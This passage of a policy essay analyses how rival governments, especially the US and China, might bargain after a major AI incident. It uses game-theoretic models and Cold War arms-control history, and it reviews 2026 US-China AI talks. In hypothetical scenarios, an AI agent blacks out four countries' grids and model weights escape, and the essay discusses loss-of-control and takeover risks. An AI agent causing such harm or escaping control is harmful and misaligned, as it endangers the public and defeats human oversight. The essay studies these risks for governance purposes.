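Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose a condition has no effect, and a coin toss decides whether each case meets it. There is a 1 in 64 chance that both clear successes meet it and the other four cases don't. But a researcher who considers 20 such conditions has about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fits all six cases.

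The responses to the three nuclear accidents also influenced each other, so the accidents provide less evidence than three independent cases would. American power companies founded an inspection institute after Three Mile Island, and it became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. The Chernobyl conventions left governments less to agree on after Fukushima.

Fame also skews the choice of cases. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, and its source was obvious, but it rarely appears in such comparisons. An international convention on major industrial accidents came more than eight years later, and few countries have ratified it. Other treaties, such as those on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, needed no disaster. A list of disasters leaves these out, so it makes disasters look more necessary for treaties than they are.

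Hindsight also affects the scoring. People know that the IAEA delivered two treaties in 1986, so they can easily call it a trusted institution. In January 2020 the WHO also looked capable, with nearly every country as a member and binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Researchers could reduce the problem by collecting every disaster above a certain level of harm and scoring each one from documents written before anybody knew the outcome. Until someone does that, the five conditions are best used as questions to ask about a new incident.

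### Two AI incidents

Suppose that after the four-country blackout, the developer admits within three days that the agent ran on its model and publishes logs that outside engineers confirm. The harm crossed borders and its cause is clear, but no AI institution has the IAEA's membership, expertise and experience of drafting treaties. The four governments would have to use another body's forum or start with their own energy regulators.

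The easiest agreement for governments would be a duty to warn each other, adapted from the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents. A government would report which model was involved, when the trouble started, what the agent could reach, where other copies were running and what users should disconnect. Governments should change the convention's trigger, however, because a developer could say, as Shcherbina did after Chernobyl, that it had not expected the harm to leave the country. The automatic triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose, such as escaped model weights, would leave less room for that excuse.

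If Chernobyl is a fair guide, the four governments could finish such an agreement within a year. They would find it much harder to agree to limit what agents may control or how companies train them, because those limits would burden the developer's home country, as the Swiss amendment would have burdened countries with old reactors. Without such limits, another agent could fail in the same way, though governments would have better warning.

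Suppose a new respiratory virus kills 50,000 people in a dozen countries. One government's intelligence service believes that a small group designed it with help from a rival country's AI model. The rival government says the virus came from animals. The developer's logs contain suspicious biology questions, but thousands of students ask similar ones. Officials would argue about whether anyone engineered the virus and whether the model made a difference.

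The WHO already exists and the harm is plainly international, but COVID-19 suggests that this would not be enough. The accused government would have a strong reason to delay any treaty that implied it was at fault. The ozone talks offer a little more hope, because governments acted on a strong suspicion and left room to adjust later. Governments might take the same approach here by requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers and the sequences they order. This would help against engineered pathogens whether or not AI had a part in this one, and no government would have to admit fault. Limits on the biological knowledge of AI models would probably have to wait until investigators agreed on what had happened.

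## How rival states would bargain after a shock

A major AI incident would probably make rival governments more afraid of the technology, but fear alone may not be enough to make them limit its development. A government that accepts a limit could lose far more than one that agrees to report accidents, because a rival may keep developing AI and gain a military or economic lead.

### A model with two states

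Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. A state that races alone gains a lead worth *a*, and the other state loses the same amount. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead. Each state would lose *L* in a catastrophe, wherever it began. The probability of a catastrophe is *p0* if neither state races, *p1* if one does and *p2* if both do.

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it can hold back too and lose *p0L* on average, or race and get *a − p1L* on average. Holding back is the best reply if *a ≤ (p1 − p0)L*, meaning the lead is worth no more than the extra harm expected from racing. If the state expects its rival to race, holding back is the best reply only if *a ≤ (p2 − p1)L*.

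As an invented example, suppose the lead is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Before the shock, both governments estimate the three probabilities at 0.01, 0.06 and 0.10. Afterwards, both raise them to 0.02, 0.20 and 0.27.

| Choice | Expected result before the shock | Expected result after both revise |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −1 each | −2 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, −16 for the other | −10 for the racer, −30 for the other |
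| Both race | −10 each | −27 each |

Before the shock, racing adds 5 to expected harm if the rival restrains itself and 4 if the rival also races. The lead is worth more than the added harm in either case, so both states race. Each ends up with −10, although both would have preferred the −1 that comes from mutual restraint. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma when they consider a pause.

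After the shock, racing against a restrained rival adds expected harm of 18, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. Racing against a rival that is already racing adds only 7, so racing is still the best reply to racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each government needs assurance about what the other will do.

A government may not need much confidence in its rival to choose restraint. Compared with racing, restraint leaves it better off by 8 if its rival also shows restraint, and worse off by 3 if its rival races. Restraint is therefore the better bet if the government thinks there is at least a 27% chance that its rival will show restraint. If the lead were worth 15, that chance would have to be at least 73%.

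In this model, an incident that led only Washington or only Beijing to revise its estimates would not produce restraint. The other government would still believe that racing is the better choice whatever happens, so it would race. The frightened government could foresee this and would race too, because a payoff of −27 is better than −30.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies and ministries want different things. It offers only two choices, and nobody can measure the probabilities it uses. It also assumes the states choose only once. If they chose every year, and each responded to any racing by the other by racing from then on, restraint could last even under the pre-shock estimates. Each state would have to value the next year's result at least 36% as much as the current year's, and notice quickly when the other started to race.

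### Why rivals miss bargains that suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 would leave both better off than war.

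Fearon gave two main reasons why rival states may still fail to make such a deal. First, each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, a state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal if power later shifts in its favour. He thought disputes over things that cannot be divided mattered less, because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

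Both problems would be serious after an AI incident. Suppose the agent behind the four-country blackout ran on an American model, and American officials concluded that stronger models would be even harder to control. If they told Beijing so, Chinese officials would have to consider whether Washington was exaggerating to slow them down. Statements alone would not settle the question, but the United States could make its warning believable by giving something up, such as by halting its own largest training runs first or handing over logs that Chinese engineers could examine.

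The commitment problem is harder, because AI could change the balance of power quickly. A government that is slightly behind may accept limits today, but it has to consider what its rival will do if a breakthrough means one side no longer needs the agreement. A promise to share the benefits later offers little assurance if nobody will be able to enforce it.

Rivals may also disagree because a catastrophe would harm one more than the other. Suppose both governments accept the new probabilities, but one estimates its own harm from a catastrophe at only 50, perhaps because few of its hospitals and power companies depend on AI. Racing against a restrained rival then adds expected harm of 9, which is less than the lead is worth, so that government races, and its rival does too.

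Suspicion of sabotage does even more damage. If the victims of the blackout believe a rival state caused it, they will see it as evidence about that state rather than about AI. They may not revise their estimate of how likely an AI accident is, and they will trust that state less to keep an agreement. A joint investigation could help, but it would mean showing a suspected attacker how the grid works.

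### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It carried a radio transmitter and hurt nobody, but the rocket that launched it was a version of a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower tried to calm the public. Two months later, the United States made its first attempt to launch a satellite, and the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

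Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency ARPA, and Congress had approved about $1 billion for education in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. By then Washington had committed to a large build-up.

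In the model, Sputnik raised *a* by convincing Americans that a lead in rockets was worth much more than they had thought. An AI incident could have the same effect. An agent that blacks out four countries by mistake also shows that software can do so, and some generals will want that ability before their rivals have it. Once the lead is worth more than 18, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even with the more frightening probabilities.

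The cause of the incident probably determines which effect is larger. A government whose own model escaped would have reason to fear the technology, while one that suffered a successful foreign attack would have reason to want better models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already makes the second argument. In November 2026 he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

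Sputnik is an imperfect comparison because the launch was a rival's success, rather than a failure that killed people. The rivals could also still cooperate during the race. In late 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a pause in nuclear testing that lasted almost three years.

### Four ways the rivalry could settle

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four broad outcomes and rate the dangers of each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks AI will probably cause human extinction unless development changes course. Their ratings are judgements, and people who think AI is easier to control would rate some outcomes quite differently.

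| Outcome | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch development | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

For a coordinated halt, governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor and stop frontier AI. They would use it once they agreed that the danger was great enough. Building it first is practical because governments that disagree about the danger may still agree that they should be able to stop. A halt would delay the benefits of AI, possibly for decades, and Barnett and Scher concede that it would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

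Under a US national project, the government would take control of frontier AI development and try to reach decisive superiority first. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without endorsing it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.) It suggests a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start. A separate division would plan for military threats from rivals.

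Warnings would also have to reach national leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system for urgent warnings that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A national project is weakest at its end, when the United States would have to use its superiority without violence, leave its rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse admits this may be impossible. This is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem, because Beijing would have to trust an American promise that it could no longer enforce, and it might prefer to act while it still could.

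Under light-touch development, private companies would continue to compete with little government control. This is close to the present American approach. It would bring economic benefits quickly and provoke other countries less than a national project would. Barnett and Scher think it cannot last, because governments will intervene once AI becomes important enough to their armies and economies. Some propose investing heavily in defensive technology, but Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, since biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against.

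**Mutual threats of sabotage.** Each state would slow down because it expected rivals to sabotage any attempt to pull far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs, and in the extreme bomb its data centres. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

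Arithmetic helps explain the appeal of threatening sabotage. Suppose sabotage would wipe out a lone racer's lead with probability *s*, making the lead worth only 10 × (1 − *s*). Even with the estimates from before the shock, sabotage that worked at least half the time would lead each state to show restraint as long as it expected the other to. If sabotage worked at least 60% of the time, each would show restraint whatever the other did, without needing a treaty or trust.

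Deterrence through sabotage requires each side to see what the other is doing, and Barnett and Scher doubt that this will last. Today's training runs use many thousands of chips and are hard to hide, but better methods might need fewer. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) also argues that the nuclear comparison is misleading, because a nuclear launch is obvious, while AI improves in small steps and nobody has agreed which step would justify an attack.

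Supporters can fairly answer that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it. But the calculation leaves out retaliation, and a major AI incident would make this the most dangerous of the four arrangements. If each side expects sabotage, a data centre that fails for ordinary reasons may look like an attack.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

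On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' existing trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

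Discussing AI safety through the trade talks gave both governments an existing place to meet and senior people to send, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt those discussions. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Presidents Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit later that week. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's state news agency, Xinhua, referred to artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the hotline Moscow and Washington set up in 1963. But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

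Bessent described the aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange methods for testing models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said neither country should have illusions about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how it would handle alerts.

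Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China wants to cooperate on safety but has long objected to outside limits on its development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI. China could see a joint slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead, and catching up may be worth more to China than staying ahead is to the United States.

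Washington could try to make restraint more attractive by offering China access to better chips, but it has been restricting access instead. Its rule against renting restricted chips abroad came out on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but made no major breakthrough. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in China's account, the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for stable relations.

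The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account did not mention specific limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made the narrower statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

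| Measure | What had happened by early December 2026 | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | One round took place in September. The second was due on 27 November, but no public account of it is known | No |
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it. No start date is known | No published duty to use it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent said he expected it | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent announced it after the Shenzhen meeting | No published text or means of checking |
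| Military crisis talks | Officials met in Washington and Shanghai in November | They create no known duties on AI |
| American chip restrictions | In force | Yes, on companies, under American law |

The only measure in the table that clearly binds anyone is one that Washington imposed by itself in order to stay ahead.

Shortly before the second round of the China-US AI dialogue (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more ambitious than an alert channel but would still not require either country to stop developing stronger models.

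Even the channel depends on information that the governments may not have. If the blackout happened tomorrow, Washington might have nothing reliable to tell Beijing on the first day. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the United States still has no federal reporting law specific to AI companies, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but several agencies share the work, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a model.

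A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have since improved. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, although a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished.

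In the two-state model, restraint fails if only one government becomes more worried. The channel could still help by giving both governments a trusted way to share evidence, which might matter more than a fast phone call. Regular meetings before an incident would give each side some idea of whether to believe the other.

Personal trust between the leaders may help too, but it is a poor basis for a lasting limit. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January want tighter chip controls. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that his successor would keep his promises.

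### Other states and the Security Council

On 23 September, as Xi's state visit to Washington began, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. They warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The session gave governments without frontier developers a chance to hear the warning directly, but the council is unlikely to impose limits because the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto any binding resolution.

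The United States has also been hostile to global rules. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser told the same council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A major incident might change that position, but he would probably accept a bilateral deal or one among a smaller group more easily.

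In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, which could both be useful even without American enthusiasm. Neither can issue binding orders. But after an incident, governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing might accept the panel's account of what happened, if the developer gave it the evidence.

Russia has the same veto and a history of arms control with Washington. Its president joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint statement. The Korea Times lists nuclear risk reduction, UN reform, energy supplies and international courts among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

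Some smaller states have more influence than their size suggests. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential materials and parts. If their governments acted together, they could make an AI race slower and more expensive. But most of them depend on the United States for security, so they would find it much easier to restrict China than to restrict Washington.

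Countries harmed by an incident would have a different kind of influence. The four governments in the blackout case could threaten to ban the developer's models until its home country agreed to reporting duties or limits on agents. The threat would be stronger if the four were large customers, and stronger still if they acted through a bloc such as the European Union.

Two rivals that agreed to hold back would also have to worry about other countries. Suppose a third country keeps racing, which raises the risk of catastrophe when the first two restrain from 0.02 to 0.12, while the other probabilities stay the same. For a state whose rival restrains, racing then adds expected harm of only 8, which is less than the lead's value of 10, so the bargain fails. Washington and Beijing would therefore have reason to bring other countries with capable developers into an agreement early, even though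 each additional government would slow the negotiations.

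## Arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of rivals bargaining successfully after a shock. In the ten years after October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements on nuclear weapons. The crisis helped bring about some of them, but talks on the most famous one had begun years earlier. By December 2026, no treaty limited the size of the American or Russian nuclear arsenal.

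On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Five days later a Soviet crew shot down another spy plane over the island and killed its pilot. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev's first letter offering a way to end the crisis had taken roughly half a day to reach Kennedy.

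### What the agreements limited

| Agreement | Signed | What it did | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963 | Set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests and the number of weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1 July 1968 | Barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them | The arsenals of the five existing nuclear powers, which only promised to negotiate |
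| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Banned dangerous manoeuvres between the two navies, such as mock attacks | The number of ships and their weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Limited each side to two sites for shooting down long-range missiles | Offensive missiles |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |

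The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. One reason to restrict them was that a country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first and then shoot down whatever its enemy had left. The enemy would also build more missiles to get through the defences. In *Future Forces and Future Policies* (1973), the physicist Richard Garwin thought the treaty simply recognised that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its people anyway.

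SALT I, the first result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, with 1,618 missile silos against 1,054 and up to 950 submarine launch tubes against 710, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not cover. It was already replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three warheads, each aimed at a different target. This tripled the warheads in a silo without breaking the agreement, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Satellites could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried, and neither military wanted to give up the new missiles.

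The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* judges the Interim Agreement, unlike the ABM Treaty, insignificant as arms control. Henry Kissinger's staff expected similar criticism, predicting in their *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that critics would say nothing had been done about the offensive threat.

### How inspections shaped the test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but an underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, much like a small earthquake. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on all tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The scientists did not settle who would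 staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

The negotiators spent much of the next five years arguing over those visits. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, according to a chronology in TIME. In December 1962, after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three. He believed Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American record. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six.

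The number of inspections mattered because it affected the chance of catching a secret test. The American figure of 20 came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have had a 90% chance of visiting at least one of the ten with 20 inspections, a 58% chance with eight, and a 27% chance with three. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so their chances would have been better.

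Politicians had to decide how good the chances of detecting cheating needed to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system that still discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. American officials also relied on new data, which turned out to be wrong, suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought.

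Khrushchev publicly called the inspectors spies, but he admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford). The inspections that would have made Soviet promises believable would also have exposed Soviet weakness, which made Fearon's problem of private information harder to solve.

When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators turned to a draft that did not ban underground tests and therefore needed no inspections. They initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

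The negotiators reached a treaty in ten days by leaving out what they could not verify, but this also removed most of the treaty's effect on the arms race. American officials began preparing larger underground tests the same month they signed. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty did more for public health. An American government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

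### How much the crisis caused

The test ban draft that succeeded in July 1963 dated from August 1962, two months before the crisis. Washington had first suggested a similar ban in 1959. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the discussions behind the hotline to 1954, and in early 1962 Washington and Moscow had both submitted drafts on preventing accidental war.

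The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Cold War* (2005) that the crisis persuaded those who lived through it that nuclear weapons endangered the United States and the Soviet Union more than the two countries endangered each other. The leaders' letters from the end of the crisis support him. Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy hoped for progress "as we step back from danger".

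Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), puts more weight on Germany. He argues that the test ban was part of a wider settlement in which the Soviet Union stopped threatening West Berlin and West Germany went without nuclear weapons. Kennedy was at least as worried about China, which was close to building a bomb. He hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop, or at least isolate it, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

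The timing gives mixed evidence that the crisis led to the test ban. Khrushchev went on rejecting a limited ban on nuclear tests for months after the crisis. Secret letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June 1963 seem to have changed his mind. Kennedy then had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted more tests, by promising them a vigorous programme of underground testing and better means of detecting Soviet violations.

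The crisis also drove the arms race. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than 1,600 silos ten years later. Some of that build-up would probably have happened without Cuba, but Soviet leaders had learned how dangerous it was to be behind in the arms race.

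The Soviet Union's progress in catching up with the American missile force may have done more to bring about SALT I than fear did. Moscow had little reason to freeze the number of launchers while the Americans had several times as many. Satellite reconnaissance had barely begun in 1962, but by the time of SALT I each country could use it to count the other's silos without on-site inspections, and the agreement forbade interfering with the satellites. The talks could have started in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969.

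The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, describes the hotline and the test ban as scaffolding for the NPT and SALT I. This is partly right about the NPT, because Secretary of State Dean Rusk began sounding out allies about it in December 1962. The connection to SALT I is weak, because that agreement came nearly ten years after Cuba and under different leaders. The hotline is the agreement most plausibly produced by the crisis. Slow messages had been an obvious danger in October, the Americans formally proposed measures of this kind within seven weeks of the crisis, and the hotline cost almost nothing.

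### The Baruch Plan

A much greater shock, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, had not led to an agreement. The bombs killed more than 100,000 people by the end of that year. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

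The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy existing bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. If the Soviet Union had accepted the American proposal, it would have opened its territory and halted its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubted that better American diplomacy would have changed much, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Hiroshima had made the weapon look more valuable to him. In 1962, by contrast, both leaders had reason to fear the same war.

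An AI incident soon after one country had pulled far ahead might look more like 1946. The leader would offer to share control later, and its rival would hurry to catch up.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972, a month before SALT I, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned an entire class of weapons. The United States gave up little by accepting it. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

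The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 told Western governments how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violations in 1992.

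Governments later spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work. The convention still has no inspectorate. It has probably made biological weapons less respectable, since no government openly claims to have any, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

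In both biology and AI, the same equipment can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether a company is training a model to detect cancer or to break into power grids.

### How the limits ended

The 1972 agreements led to stronger ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and START I in 1991 required deep cuts in longer-range weapons. The global stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

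Most of the limits are no longer in force. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

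New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump declined. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and now has more than 600.

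The argument that arms control should include China has some force, but no three-way treaty has replaced the one between the United States and Russia. China says it will not join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It is in roughly the position the Soviet Union was in before SALT, and it may want to finish building up its arsenal before it negotiates.

Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded the declaration set no ambitious goals.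 The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, pointed out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

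The measures that help governments avoid mistakes have lasted best. The United States and Russia still use several such measures from the Cold War, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Each country has a centre, staffed around the clock, for sending urgent notices to the other. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that their military alert was not aimed at Russia. These arrangements survived because they required little of either side and did not limit what either could build.

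### Whether AI is similar enough

SALT I required agreement between only two governments. Frontier AI is also fairly concentrated, in a handful of American and Chinese companies that depend on a few chipmakers, and this is the best reason to take the comparison with nuclear arms control seriously. But a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to produce, while anyone can copy the files of an open-weight model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to stop AI from spreading would be very hard to enforce and could do harm by concentrating control in a few hands.

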